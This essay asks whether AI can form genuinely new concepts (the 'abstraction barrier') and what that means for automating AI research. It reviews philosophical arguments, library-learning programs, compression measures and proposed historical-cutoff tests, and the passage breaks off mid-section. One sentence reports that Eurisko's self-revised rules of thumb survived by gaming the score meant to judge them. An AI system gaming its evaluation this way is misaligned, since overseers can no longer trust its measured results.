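# The abstraction barrier as a possible limit on automated AI research

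## Does the philosophical argument behind the abstraction barrier show a limit on what AI can do?

The abstraction barrier is the hypothesis that AI systems trained on human concepts cannot discover new ones from raw data. If it is true, it could limit how much of AI research AI can do, and so slow recursive improvement, the loop in which AI helps to build better AI. The hypothesis grew out of an argument about consciousness. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, credits the hypothesis to co-author Alexander Lerchner. The report bases it on his view that computation cannot "instantiate or discover" new conceptual primitives, the basic concepts from which people build others, unless an experiencing agent connects physical reality to symbols. For this view, it cites Lerchner's *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), a paper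 on whether a computer could ever have experiences.

Lerchner uses "instantiate" to mean having a concept as a state of one's own lived experience, whereas discovering a concept means arriving at an idea that nobody had before and putting it to use. Nearly all of Lerchner's paper is about instantiation, so showing a limit on discovery requires a further premise.

### The mapmaker argument

Lerchner's target is computational functionalism, the view that having a mind is a matter of running the right computation, whatever the hardware. He starts from an older question: when does a physical object count as running a particular program? The standard answer requires a mapping, *f*, from physical states to abstract ones. Suppose the laws of physics carry the hardware from state *p* to state *p′*, while the rules of the program lead from *A* to *A′*. The hardware runs the program if

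*f*(*p*) = *A* and *f*(*p′*) = *A′*.

In a pocket calculator, *p* might be a pattern of voltages that stands for "2 + 3", and *p′* the later pattern that stands for "5". Letting the circuit run and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then doing the sum.

Lerchner accepts this definition and argues that the abstract states are concepts, which have to be formed from experience. To have the concept "red", someone must first see many red things, filter out what differs between them and keep what stays the same (the invariant). He describes this in machine-learning terms as a projection from the high-dimensional space of raw experience to a smaller space that holds only the invariant. On his account, the invariant is a physical state of the organism that extracted it and exists nowhere else.

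Lerchner therefore concludes that the mapping *f* cannot reside in the machine, because one end of it lies in the concepts of what he calls the mapmaker, a living, experiencing agent that first forms concepts and then assigns physical tokens to them. A transistor settles at a stable voltage on its own, which he calls discretization. But treating a range of voltages as the single symbol "1" is a further step, alphabetization, which he says only the mapmaker can perform. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical change in the chip that makes no difference to the program, because the people who designed the code chose to ignore it.

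Lerchner illustrates the point with a device that steps through a fixed sequence of stable voltages. The sequence is a melody under one key for translating voltages into symbols, the same melody backwards under a second, and a stream of stock market prices under a third. With a coarser or finer set of symbols, it becomes noise. The physics is identical each time, and nothing in the voltages makes one key more correct than another, so he concludes that the computation is not part of the physics.

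Lerchner therefore holds that consciousness depends on physics, concepts on consciousness, and computation on concepts. Functionalists hope to get consciousness out of computation, which would reverse this order. He argues that bigger models don't solve the problem, and neither do neural networks, because their vectors consist of floating-point numbers, each of which is a symbol from a finite alphabet. Analog chips don't solve it either, he says, because anyone who identifies a pattern of charge as a "readout" has already labelled it.

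### Would a machine without experience be less capable?

Suppose all of this is right. What would the machine then be unable to do?

Lerchner comes closest to the question when he considers clustering algorithms, which sort unlabelled data into groups and so seem to form abstractions without any experience. He grants that such an algorithm can find a statistical centroid, the middle of a group of similar cases, and he calls this a mathematical invariant. He denies only that it is a concept held by a subject. In his view, a cluster for red is just a dense region in a vector space unless an experience of red anchors it.

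That difference may be what matters for a theory of consciousness, but prediction depends on the invariant. A physicist with the concept of force can treat a dropped stone and the orbiting moon as cases of the same thing and calculate what each will do next. An AI system would have everything that calculation uses if it had an internal variable that picked out the same quantity in both cases, carried over to new cases, and yielded correct predictions there. Similarly, someone blind from birth can work out the optics of red light from wavelengths and spectra, and the results hold for sighted people too.

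Research on AI mostly uses a functional notion of this sort. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a review of the field, uses Douglas Hofstadter's definition of a concept as "a package of analogies", so whether a system has a concept depends on what it can do. Meeting this definition takes more than clustering. A centroid that groups red pixels does not by itself help anyone see that two problems in different fields have the same structure, and the review attributes part of the brittleness of AI at the time to the lack of such abilities. A machine can therefore fall well short of human concept formation, but under this definition the shortfall is one of function, which experimenters can measure and engineers can reduce.

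Philosophers of mind have not settled how many of the features of human thought are necessary for having a concept. The reply in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface* allows that many features of human conceptual thought could be systematic and important without being necessary. It also discusses colour, which is Lerchner's own example. The reply treats it as a hard question, both empirically and theoretically, whether a language model that learns which colours people find similar has a representation of colour space in which it could run simulations. Lerchner settles this question by definition, because he makes experience part of what a concept is.

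Lerchner's account of causation makes it even harder to derive a limit on capability. He writes that a logic gate switches because the voltage crosses a threshold, and that the machine would perform the same operations if its symbols referred to nothing. Critics have objected that computation does act on the world, because a program's output closes a robot's gripper and a plan held in an internal model changes what an agent does next. Lerchner can answer that the voltage closes the gripper, whatever the symbols mean to anyone, but both sides agree that the gripper closes. If meaning makes no difference to what the machine does, then nobody can infer from its absence which outputs the machine will fail to produce. Showing that no computer will ever print a new and fruitful definition would require a separate argument about what sequences of gate switches can print, which the paper does not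 give.

Lerchner's own remarks on capability mostly suggest that his argument does not limit what AI can do. He describes AI developers as building increasingly accurate predictive maps and foresees highly capable artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at human level across most cognitive tasks, as a "highly sophisticated, non-sentient tool".

One passage could be read as implying a limit. Lerchner says that a person who has the concepts "red" and "whale" can combine them and imagine a flying red whale, while AI simulates the rules of this recombination "flawlessly" but lacks the building blocks, which come from lived experience. This resembles the abstraction barrier, with humans supplying the basic concepts and machines recombining them. But it fits science poorly, because nobody has experienced quantum spin or curved spacetime. Physicists may have reached these ideas by recombining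 concepts closer to experience, in which case a flawless recombiner could do the same. Or they may have extracted them from instrument readings and mathematics, which a machine can also receive. A defender of the limit would have to name some other source for these ideas.

Lerchner's discussion of the heart is probably the best support for such a defence. A mechanical heart pumps blood, but a living one also releases hormones and exchanges signals with the nervous system. Patients with mechanical hearts often suffer subtle deficits because the device copies only the function its designers selected. Experience might similarly do something in a human scientist that a copy of the scientist's outward behaviour leaves out. Lerchner does hold that experience has effects in people, since the pain must help to cause a physical event when someone says "I am in pain". But physiologists can measure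 the missing hormone and see how its absence affects patients. To make a comparable case about discovery, someone would have to identify a step that human researchers perform and machines do not, and show that omitting it makes the machines' results worse. Looking for such a step is reasonable and doesn't require a view on consciousness.

Lerchner's other biological example is less helpful to the defender. A computer that simulates photosynthesis makes no glucose, and he thinks the same is true of a simulated mind. But researchers mostly produce proofs, forecasts, designs and code, and a correct proof is just as good if a simulated mathematician writes it. Laboratory work is more like making glucose, since a person or machine has to handle the actual chemicals.

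### Critics of the mapmaker

Several writers dispute the argument's premises, which the discussion so far has taken as given. According to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026), at least five manuscripts citing Lerchner's paper were circulating by late April 2026, weeks after it appeared. Most of the dispute is about sentience, but parts of it bear on whether a machine could form concepts of its own.

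Ma and Kanai (2026) give the most useful reply for this purpose in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*. They fully accept the melody example, agreeing that labels are arbitrary and that any theory that rests a mind on labels fails. But they deny that describing a mechanism is only labelling. Besides naming states, one can choose which parts and variables to study and which interventions to make on them, then ask at what level of detail the system's own responses are most informative. Unlike a name, a choice of variables or level can be wrong about the system, because it can predict effects that fail to appear when someone intervenes. For example, calling a high voltage "1" is a convention, but whether that voltage opens the next gate depends on the device.

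They add that the melody example concerns a single run. One fixed sequence of states fits many computations, but a working mechanism has many possible runs, including how it would have responded to inputs it never received. A mapping has to fit all of those runs, and far fewer mappings do.

Suppose that on Monday someone fixes the key for translating the device's voltages into market prices, and the device then correctly outputs Tuesday's closing prices. The forecast is still correct if a musician hears the same voltages as a melody. Someone who picks the key on Wednesday can read Tuesday's prices into almost any sufficiently long and varied sequence, but then the information is in the key. Being able to relabel the outputs doesn't make a predictor less accurate, so the example doesn't show a limit on what AI can do.

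Lerchner anticipates a version of the mechanistic reply. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini individuates computations by how a mechanism is organised, and Lerchner objects that sorting continuous states into a finite set of digits is already the work of a mapmaker. Ma and Kanai answer that this conflates a way of dividing up states, which experiments can refute, with a name, which they cannot. They concede that the theorist still supplies the boundary and the variables, and that their conclusion holds only if evidence constrains that choice. They also do not claim that any existing computer is conscious. Their modest version is enough for concept formation. If a feature inside a network predicts the effects of interventions equally well whatever anyone calls it, and experimenters do find such features, then its usefulness does not depend on a mapmaker.

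In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) side with Lerchner. They trace his argument to John Searle's Chinese Room of 1980, in which a man follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters without understanding them, and to Alfred Korzybski's statement that the map is not the territory. Against the mechanists, they argue that two different machines can share a computation only if it is an abstract type. In their view, taking the mechanism into account narrows the type but leaves it just as abstract, so someone still has to decide which systems belong to it.

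Bishop and Nasuto's defence of the philosophy does not support a limit on what AI can do. They accept that computational descriptions can be extraordinarily accurate and powerful predictors, but object that an accurate description of a thing is not the thing itself. A weather model that correctly forecasts a storm is not a storm, though it is still useful for forecasting. Borrowing from defenders of the mechanistic view, they also list what current language models lack: perception directed at the world, integrated loops of action, management of goals, and revision of their own models. All four are things a system does or fails to do, and they could well matter for discovery.

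Another objection is to the claim that an experiencing agent must come first. gentic.news' *Mapmaker*, an unsigned essay that draws on the physicist Howard Pattee, points to the genetic code. Cells read a four-letter chemical alphabet in triplets and translate these into twenty amino acids and a stop signal. The enzymes that enforce the translation are themselves products of it, and no mind set the system up. Lerchner could reply that triplets become symbols only when a biologist describes them, much as he says that a clock contains no time until someone reads it. He could also count the cell among the mapmakers, since he holds that organisms divide up their surroundings through their metabolism, without deliberate choice. But then he would have to credit the earliest cells with experience or stop requiring it. The essay makes the general principle doubtful and offers a case where variation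 and selection produced a working code without understanding at any stage, though it does not show that silicon can do what cells did.

### If experience were the missing part, sensors would not supply it

Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI may have to shift towards interactive learning and reinforcement learning to get past the barrier. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts to a score for the results. Such a system would form abstractions directly from sensor data and refine them by interacting with the physical world.

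Three months earlier, Lerchner had argued that contact with the world does not make a machine experience anything. He calls the opposite belief the transduction fallacy and argues against it by following a signal through a robot. A sensor turns heat into a voltage, and a converter that a human calibrated turns the voltage into a whole number. The control program takes in only numbers and puts out more numbers, which motors turn back into force. Connecting the program to a camera is like connecting a weather model to live instruments, which does not turn the model into the atmosphere. He says the same of neural networks that map raw sensor readings straight to motor commands, because the chips they run on still work with floating-point symbols.

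Bishop and Nasuto take an even firmer position. Nasuto and colleagues built a mobile robot controlled by living rat neurons grown on an array of electrodes, and Bishop and Nasuto report that even this robot showed no evidence of understanding. In their view, a robot lacks a metabolism and with it a stake in its own survival.

The strong form of the hypothesis is therefore hard to reconcile with the proposed remedy, even though Lerchner is an author of both papers. If forming new concepts requires subjective experience, a robot that learns by reinforcement can't form them any more than a chatbot can, and the remedy fails. If the remedy does work, the robot forms new concepts with no more subjective experience than the chatbot had, so a lack of experience wasn't what limited the chatbot.

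The two can be reconciled by weakening the hypothesis. Lerchner grants that a body solves what he calls the referential side of symbol grounding, the problem of how symbols come to be about things. An embodied system can tie its internal symbols to data from outside, whereas a system with only a dictionary can tie words only to other words. If discovery needs only reference and feedback, interactive learning is a sensible prescription. But the barrier is then a claim about training data. Human writing mostly records distinctions that humans have already drawn, and a system that learns from little else may rarely be pushed to draw new ones. That claim could well be true, but it doesn't depend on the mapmaker argument, and a camera and a good reward signal might be enough to overcome the barrier.

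Another reconciliation is to take "computation alone" literally. The argument may then require only that an experiencing agent be involved somewhere in the chain, such as the engineers who calibrated the sensors. Every AI system that people have built meets that condition, so the condition limits none of them. Choosing an alphabet also doesn't determine what anyone can express in it. Whoever marked the degrees on a thermometer did not thereby know the gas laws, which took further work on the readings. A vector of a thousand 32-bit numbers has 2³²⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, and engineers have assigned meanings to at most a tiny fraction of them.

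The DeepMind report is in tension with the strong form. Genewein and colleagues allow that large groups of AI systems might reach superintelligence, meaning they would outperform large organisations of human experts, even if the barrier keeps each system near human level. But a group of computers is still only computing, so if computation cannot discover primitives, the group cannot either. It would have to outdo human science without forming any basic concept of its own. If that is possible, the barrier matters much less than it first appears to.

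Their main example is a model trained only on texts from before Newton, which they think would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity. The example depends on what those texts leave out. People at the time had all the experience that Lerchner's argument requires, including a lifetime of watching things fall, yet according to the report itself, human societies needed millennia of slow testing to get from that experience to today's concepts.

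## What makes a concept new, and can that be measured?

According to Genewein and colleagues, a model trained on pre-Newtonian texts would lack concepts such as universal gravitation. Yet universal gravitation is easy to describe as a combination of older ideas. Kepler had worked out how planets move and Galileo how bodies fall, and Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, describes Newton's early work on orbits as relating the mathematics of the heavens to that of earthly mechanics. If Newton's result was a new concept, then combining old ideas can produce new concepts. If it was only a combination, then a machine that can only combine old ideas could have found it. Testing the abstraction barrier requires a definition that separates new concepts from mere combinations, preferably one that yields a number.

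### Combining, exploring and changing the rules

The best-known classification comes from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, whose *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) distinguishes three ways of arriving at a new idea. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas that people had linked only indirectly, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity finds out what is possible within an accepted set of rules, which Boden calls a conceptual space. A chemist does this by using an existing theory of molecules to identify a compound nobody has described. Transformational creativity alters or drops one of the rules. Friedrich August Kekulé did this when he proposed that benzene is a ring, which broke the rule that all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms. His proposal opened up the field of aromatic chemistry.

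In these terms, machines limited by the abstraction barrier could achieve the first two kinds of creativity but not the third. In 2009, however, Boden considered combination the hardest kind for a computer, because a program can pair ideas endlessly but needs extensive knowledge to tell which pairs are worth keeping. Language models have since acquired much of that knowledge from human writing. Boden thought programs could change their own rules more easily. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she points to evolutionary programs that do so at random, and says the hard part is stating clearly what makes a result valuable.

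Boden also concedes that there is no clear border between exploration and transformation. Any rule change, however trivial, permits something that was impossible before, so someone has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins treats transformation as exploration one level up, a search through possible sets of rules. Boden answers that exploration leaves all the starting rules as they were and transformation does not. That difference is real, but it gives little support to an abstraction barrier, because a program that can search through molecules can also search through lists of rules. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025), a framework for creative reasoning in language models, for example, includes an operation that changes the rules that determine which solutions are admissible.

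In *Transformational Creativity in Science*, Schapiro, Black and Varshney (2025) try to measure how fundamental a change is. They draw a field's rules as a graph in which each rule points to those it presupposes, and axioms presuppose nothing. A rule's transformative potential is the number of other rules that depend on it, directly or indirectly. They prove that an axiom always has the highest score. Any rule that depends on a derived rule also depends on the axiom beneath it, and the axiom has at least one more dependant, the derived rule itself. In special relativity, for example, new axioms about space, time and the speed of light force a change in the formula for momentum, from *mv* to *mv*/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²).

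The theorem follows almost directly from how they set up the graph, and the score depends on how finely someone writes out the rules. The score also measures the consequences of a change, which can be large even when the change is easy to make. Another of their examples is non-Euclidean geometry, which replaces a single axiom in Euclid's short list. A program could negate each axiom in turn in a fraction of a second, but mathematicians spent about two thousand years trying to prove the replaced axiom from the others before they seriously considered the consequences of denying it.

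Boden also distinguishes ideas that are psychologically new, meaning the person who has them never had them before, from ideas that are historically new, meaning nobody did. A twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to knitting up a ravelled sleeve has been creative, she argues, even though Shakespeare wrote it first. Boden holds that anyone who wants to explain creative ability should study psychological novelty. The abstraction barrier is a claim about ability, so this applies to it. Requiring historically new basic concepts would also disqualify nearly every working scientist. But psychological novelty is hard to establish for a language model trained on text about almost every concept humans have, because the model may be recalling a concept it appears to have rediscovered.

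### Counting symbols

A more precise approach is to ask how a concept helps whoever has it. Under the principle of minimum description length, the best account of some data is the one that takes the fewest symbols to write down, counting both the account and whatever it leaves unexplained. A concept is worth adding if naming it reduces that total.

Suppose a pattern of 5 symbols occurs 40 times. Writing it out every time takes 200 symbols. Defining a name for it takes 6, one for the name and 5 for the pattern, and using the name 40 times takes another 40, for a total of 46. In general, naming a pattern of *k* symbols that occurs *n* times saves symbols if (*n* − 1)(*k* − 1) is more than 2, so a 5-symbol pattern only needs to appear twice.

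The saving in search can be far larger. With 10 basic symbols, there are 10¹⁵ candidates for a solution 15 symbols long. If adding one symbol shortens the solution to 5 symbols, there are 11⁵, or 161,051. A computer that checks a million candidates a second would need up to 32 years for the first search and about a sixth of a second for the second. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power available to AI grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would take almost ten years to match the gain from this one symbol.

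Adding a symbol that the solution doesn't use makes the search longer. For a 15-symbol solution, an eleventh symbol raises the number of candidates from 10¹⁵ to 11¹⁵, about four times as many. A system that named everything it encountered would slow its own search, so it has to choose what to name.

In these examples the new symbol abbreviates old ones, but the hypothesis is about conceptual primitives, which can't be defined in existing terms. The same accounting works for primitives. If 100 bodies collide in pairs, the ratio between the two changes in velocity is always the same for any given pair, so a complete record has 4,950 ratios. Assuming that each body has a fixed quantity, its mass, makes the record almost fifty times shorter, because it then needs only 100 numbers and a rule for dividing one by another. Watching a single body move doesn't reveal its mass, but the assumption also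 makes it possible to predict the ratio for two bodies that have never collided.

### Programs that build their own vocabulary

Library-learning programs do this accounting automatically. An influential early one was DreamCoder, which Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, built to solve tasks by writing short programs. It works in cycles of three phases:

- In the first phase, it searches for programs that fit a few examples of each task.
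- In the second, it rewrites its solutions in equivalent forms, looks for pieces that recur, and adds a piece to its library if doing so reduces the combined length of the library and the solutions.
- In the third, it trains a neural network on past tasks and on problems it has made up from the library, so that it learns which routines to try first.

The rewriting exposes structure hidden in the first solutions. DreamCoder extracted the general operation of doing something to each item in a list, which programmers call *map*, from one program that doubles every number and another that subtracts one from every number. In its list-processing tasks, it learned to filter a list, then used that to find the largest number, then the *n*th largest, and finally to sort a list. With the library, sorting takes five function calls, and DreamCoder found the program in less than ten minutes. The same program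 takes 32 calls in the original language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years.

DreamCoder's gains carried over to tasks it had not trained on. With ten minutes per problem, it solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems from a programming competition before learning and 79.6% afterwards. In another experiment, it started with only arithmetic and general operations on sequences, and was given numerical examples of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. Over eight cycles it learned 93% of these laws and identities. It also built vector sums, inner products, and a general inverse-square pattern that it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force.

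All these concepts were new to the program, but people already knew them. Ellis and colleagues also helped the program by choosing families of tasks in which the same ideas recur and by supplying data that people had already divided into the relevant quantities. The experiments still refute the claim that computation can never add a useful concept to those it starts with, but they don't show that a machine can do this when nobody has prepared the tasks.

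### Expressible in principle, out of reach in practice

Anyone could rewrite DreamCoder's sorting program in the language the system started with. Likewise, replacing any explicitly defined concept with its definition loses only brevity. Gerhard Gentzen published a similar result for proofs in 1935, showing that any proof in standard first-order logic that uses intermediate lemmas can be turned into one that uses none. Aryal explains that every formula in the resulting proof is already part of the theorem or its assumptions, apart from the substitution of particular terms for variables. So a proof in this logic never strictly needs an idea from outside the theorem and its assumptions.

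Replacing names with their definitions makes a statement longer. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) measures how much longer in Mathlib, a library of roughly 500,000 definitions and theorems for the proof checker Lean. It calculates how long each entry becomes when names are repeatedly replaced with definitions until only primitive terms remain. As written, entries are typically 50 to 120 tokens long, however many layers of definitions lie beneath them. The expanded length roughly doubles with each layer, and there are up to about 300 layers. The longest expanded entry, a result in algebraic geometry, has about 10¹⁰⁴ primitive terms, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

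Aksenov and colleagues also prove that how much names help depends on the structure of what is being written. Writing 999 as a row of ones takes 999 symbols, but with names for ten and a hundred it takes 27, nine of each kind. Naming another power of ten extends tenfold the range of numbers that can be written concisely. For arbitrary strings, where order matters and the contents follow no pattern, they prove that names extend the length that can be written concisely by at most a constant factor, even if the number of names grows as a fixed power of string length. Mathlib's figures resemble the case of numbers. Concepts therefore help only where a subject has structure to exploit, whether a human or a machine is looking for them.

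If a concept only helps a machine find what it could already express, the barrier may be a matter of how much search is needed. In that case, a system that lacks the concept should fail with a little search and succeed with enough, and supplying the concept should help about as much as a large increase in computing power. If the barrier is absolute, no amount of search will help. Ellis and colleagues let a program search for 24 hours per task without learning. It tried up to 400 million candidates per task and still solved fewer tasks than DreamCoder. But that result is expected under both views, since 400 million is a tiny share of even the 10¹⁵ candidates in the example above.

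### The vocabulary gap

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, turn this kind of accounting into a definition. They call the difficulty of inventing and keeping new primitives, as opposed to recombining existing ones, the vocabulary gap. Let *L*(*f*) be the length of the shortest solution to a task *f* that a system can find within a fixed search budget, and *L′*(*f*) the same length after it has gained a new primitive *π*. If the system finds no solution, the length counts as infinite. For a family of tasks *F*, they call the primitive generative if it meets two conditions. The first is that it repays its own cost across the family:

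cost(*π*) + Σ *L′*(*f*) < Σ *L*(*f*), summed over all *f* in *F*.

The second is that it makes some previously impossible tasks possible, so *L*(*f*) is infinite and *L′*(*f*) is finite for those tasks.

The definition requires a primitive to be useful across a family of problems, which excludes labels that merely abbreviate one case. It also makes newness depend on the search budget. In the worked example, the added symbol makes a solution reachable with a budget of a million candidates, but a budget of 10¹⁵ would reach that solution without the symbol.

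The two conditions need correcting before they can be used together. If the system cannot solve one of the tasks without the primitive, the right-hand sum is infinite. The first condition then holds for any primitive that makes every task in the family solvable, even if it lengthens the solutions to all the other tasks. If a task remains unsolvable with the primitive, both sums are infinite and the condition fails, however much the primitive helps with other tasks. Comparing lengths only over the tasks that the system can solve both with and without the primitive would fix this. Cao and Yang prove no theorem from their definitions and describe the framework as mainly conceptual.

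Cao and Yang's argument that current AI falls short is also conceptual. Models learn their concepts from training data, which mostly shows people using concepts such as "eigenvalue" and "entropy" and rarely shows them inventing any. Training a model to predict the next token rewards a new abstraction only indirectly. Cao and Yang rank systems on four levels. The first is for assistants that answer directly, and the second is for systems that improve their answers against a fixed test. DreamCoder is on the third level because it adds to its own vocabulary, but people supply the tasks and the scoring. They place no system on the fourth level, which is for systems that also revise their own standards.

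Cao and Yang come closest to a formal limit when they cite a result from Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard. As they summarise it, an autonomous system cannot discover anything outside the range of outputs it could originally generate if its retraining preserves that range. But a standard language model gives every string of tokens some probability, however small, so its range already includes every definition that can be written in those tokens. The practical difficulty is finding the right one, which is again a matter of how much search it takes.

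### When a concept changes the standard

The strongest objection to the search-cost view is that it treats the tasks and the test of success as fixed, when some concepts change what counts as data or as a good answer. A program that checked proposed molecules against the rule that carbon atoms form strings would have rejected Kekulé's ring. Newton's theory is a stronger example. Aryal notes that astronomy had long been a branch of geometry whose task was to describe where the planets appear, and that Newton strengthened the case for Kepler's system even though rival models fitted the observations about as well. An automatic scorer that rewarded only accurate planetary positions would have had little reason to prefer Newton's theory.

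Cao and Yang use the term "verifier gap" for the difficulty of judging whether a new primitive is worth keeping. Sometimes the standard is clear but slow or expensive to apply, as when a drug needs years of clinical trials. In harder cases, the current standard cannot measure the concept's value, because the tasks that would justify the concept cannot yet be expressed. They give entropy, information and the gene as examples of concepts whose value became clear through later theories, experiments and technologies.

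Some of these cases are less radical than they look, because the new concept can be judged by a broader standard that people already had or could have had. Kekulé's ring broke a rule about molecules, but chemists could still judge it by how benzene behaves in the laboratory. A scorer that counted the symbols needed to describe planets and falling bodies together would have favoured Newton. But the formula takes the family of tasks as given, and a system that is excellent at finding concepts for a given family can still be poor at choosing the family. Deciding that planets and falling bodies belong in one family was a large part of what Newton contributed.

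People are often poor at this too. Boden gives the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, whose contemporaries reviled him for saying that doctors could prevent childbed fever by washing their hands. Cao and Yang think human science partly overcomes the problem because many researchers follow their own curiosity, and the community finds out later which ideas were fruitful. They suggest that populations of AI systems could likewise keep apparently useless concepts for a while. The verifier gap is therefore a serious obstacle for a machine that learns from one fixed score, but it is no reason to think that only humans can overcome it.

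### The abstraction gap

Duraisamy (2025), in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, describes an "abstraction gap" between low-level statistical regularities and the mechanisms that scientists reason about, such as conservation laws and broken symmetries. This differs slightly from the abstraction barrier, because a model could close the gap by using existing concepts as a physicist does, without inventing any. His claim that language models still work with surface statistics is also hard to reconcile with a proof that AI produced in 2026, which shows that the equations of fluid flow allow infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

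He calls the slow search for new patterns "thinking" and the fast use of known ones "reasoning". He says that thinking enlarges the vocabulary available to reasoning, and that this may be why breakthroughs often seem obvious afterwards. In the worked example, the solution takes a fraction of a second to find once someone has the eleventh symbol.

Duraisamy also reports evidence against a complete gap. Markus Buehler let AI systems repeatedly expand graphs of linked concepts without a predefined scheme. The graphs developed hubs and bridges between distant areas, much as human scientific knowledge does. This suggests that the systems can organise concepts on their own. Showing that a hub is a useful new concept would also require showing that it makes some later problem easier.

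### What a fair test would need

Douglas Lenat's AM, a program from the 1970s, shows why impressions of novelty are not enough. It looked for interesting mathematical concepts by mutating small programs in the language Lisp. Boden mentions it when discussing programs that transform their own conceptual space. But Cao and Yang recount that Lenat and John Seely Brown later traced much of AM's apparent success to its encoding of concepts as Lisp programs, because random changes to these programs often happened to produce meaningful mathematics. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could revise its own rules of thumb, and some of these rules survived by gaming the score meant to judge them.

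Direct measurement is possible, at least for proofs. Aryal calculated how much a formal proof could be shortened by proving each repeated piece once and reusing it, and what share of that saving the proof achieves. The share was 73% in Mathlib and 31% in a sample of AI-written projects from OpenAI. Among proofs that call no automated tools, the shares were 86% and 55%. Mathlib is a polished library whose contributors review one another's work, so editing may explain part of the difference. The measure also does not distinguish a new idea from a tidy reuse of an old one, so determining whether a particular AI proof contains a new concept requires further evidence.

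A fair test of the barrier would need at least the following:

- The testers should know what the system started with, including its training data, its basic operations and any hints in the encoding. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed one way to control this, by training a model only on what people knew before Einstein's discovery.
- They should remove the suspected concept and see whether performance falls at the same search budget. This works even if the concept has no name or is an old word with a new meaning.
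- The concept should help with tasks that played no part in forming it, and the saving should exceed the cost of learning and storing it.
- The testers should try several budgets, because failure at one budget may show only that it was too small.
- The system should be free to change its working rules and choose its own problems, but the final judgement should rest on evidence it cannot influence, such as experiments that nobody has yet run.
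- For work with real or simulated experiments, testers should also check the steps that Duraisamy asks for: whether the system notices that data violate its assumptions, proposes hypotheses that could turn out false, and revises its concepts after a failed prediction.
- Human discoveries should face the same test, with any help from others counted in the same way. If Kekulé's ring fails, the test is too strict, and if every convenient abbreviation passes, it is too lenient.

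## Could a model trained only on old texts reach later ideas?

One way to know what a system started with is to train it only on old texts. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as many tokens (words and pieces of words) as today's models, but only from texts written before Newton, so it lacks later ideas such as calculus and electromagnetism. They doubt that it could reach general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics.

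They are probably right, but people with the same texts also took a long time. Newton's *Principia* appeared 228 years before general relativity, and in that time physicists gathered evidence that nobody could have worked out from older books. Astronomers found that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. A model that failed the test might be unable to form new concepts, or it might just lack the observations that led physicists to them. We would learn much more from a success, because the model would have had to form several concepts in a row without help.

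Nobody can run the experiment as described, because far too little text survives from before Newton to train a model. A modern model could write more text in the same style, but that text would contain modern ideas.

Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes a more sweeping version from the writer Adam Mastroianni. He thinks that if someone gave a very smart AI all the knowledge of ancient Greece and asked it how to land on the moon, it would answer that the moon is a god. But Anaxagoras taught in the fifth century BC that the moon was made of earth, so the training text would have included both views, and the AI's difficulty would have been telling which one to pursue.

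### The Einstein test

Hassabis's test has a much later cutoff. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he proposed in February 2026 training an AI system only on knowledge up to 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said a system that could do this would be AGI.

By 1911, much of the conceptual work for general relativity was already in print. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and, two years later, the principle that someone in a closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration. Hermann Minkowski had joined space and time into one geometry, and mathematicians had developed the tools for describing curved spaces. In 1911, Einstein used his principle to predict that the sun's gravity would bend passing starlight by 0.83 seconds of arc. He still lacked the idea that gravity is the curvature of spacetime, which later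 roughly doubled the prediction to 1.7. Testers can use this difference as a check, since a model that derives 1.7 has gone beyond the 1911 argument, which yields only 0.83.

If a model trained only on texts from before 1912 produced general relativity, that would be strong evidence against the barrier. If general relativity counts as merely a combination of Einstein's equivalence principle with existing geometry, it would still be strong evidence that the barrier is unimportant. Failure would be much weaker evidence for the barrier, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too, so a system could fail and still be at human level.

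In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models will fail to make discoveries like general relativity because they have no mechanism for abduction, the forming of a new explanatory hypothesis. He starts from Einstein's description of discovery as a jump from sense experience to axioms, followed by deduction. Observations in 1911 were too scarce for anyone to infer the theory from statistical patterns, and nobody can deduce axioms, since they are the premises. Zahavy concludes that the jump requires abduction, and he suggests that physically consistent simulations could supply such a mechanism.

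The scarcity of data shows that observations alone did not determine the theory. But Einstein also knew that his theory had to agree with Newton's where gravity is weak and with special relativity where gravity is absent. A program can propose theories and discard those that violate such constraints. Testing would show whether language models do this well enough, and Zahavy concedes that a model could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions if someone gave it those assumptions.

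Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose a more general version in *The Einstein Test*. A committee of experts would choose a historical breakthrough that the system has not seen. The testers would then supply a dataset of all knowledge from before the breakthrough and nothing later. The system could train on this dataset and consult it again during the test, which is closer to how scientists work than answering from memory.

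### How large the models are

Telling a modern model to ignore what it learned about later events does not reliably remove that knowledge, especially where it is only causally related to the question, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a paper on using such models in psychology. Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text.

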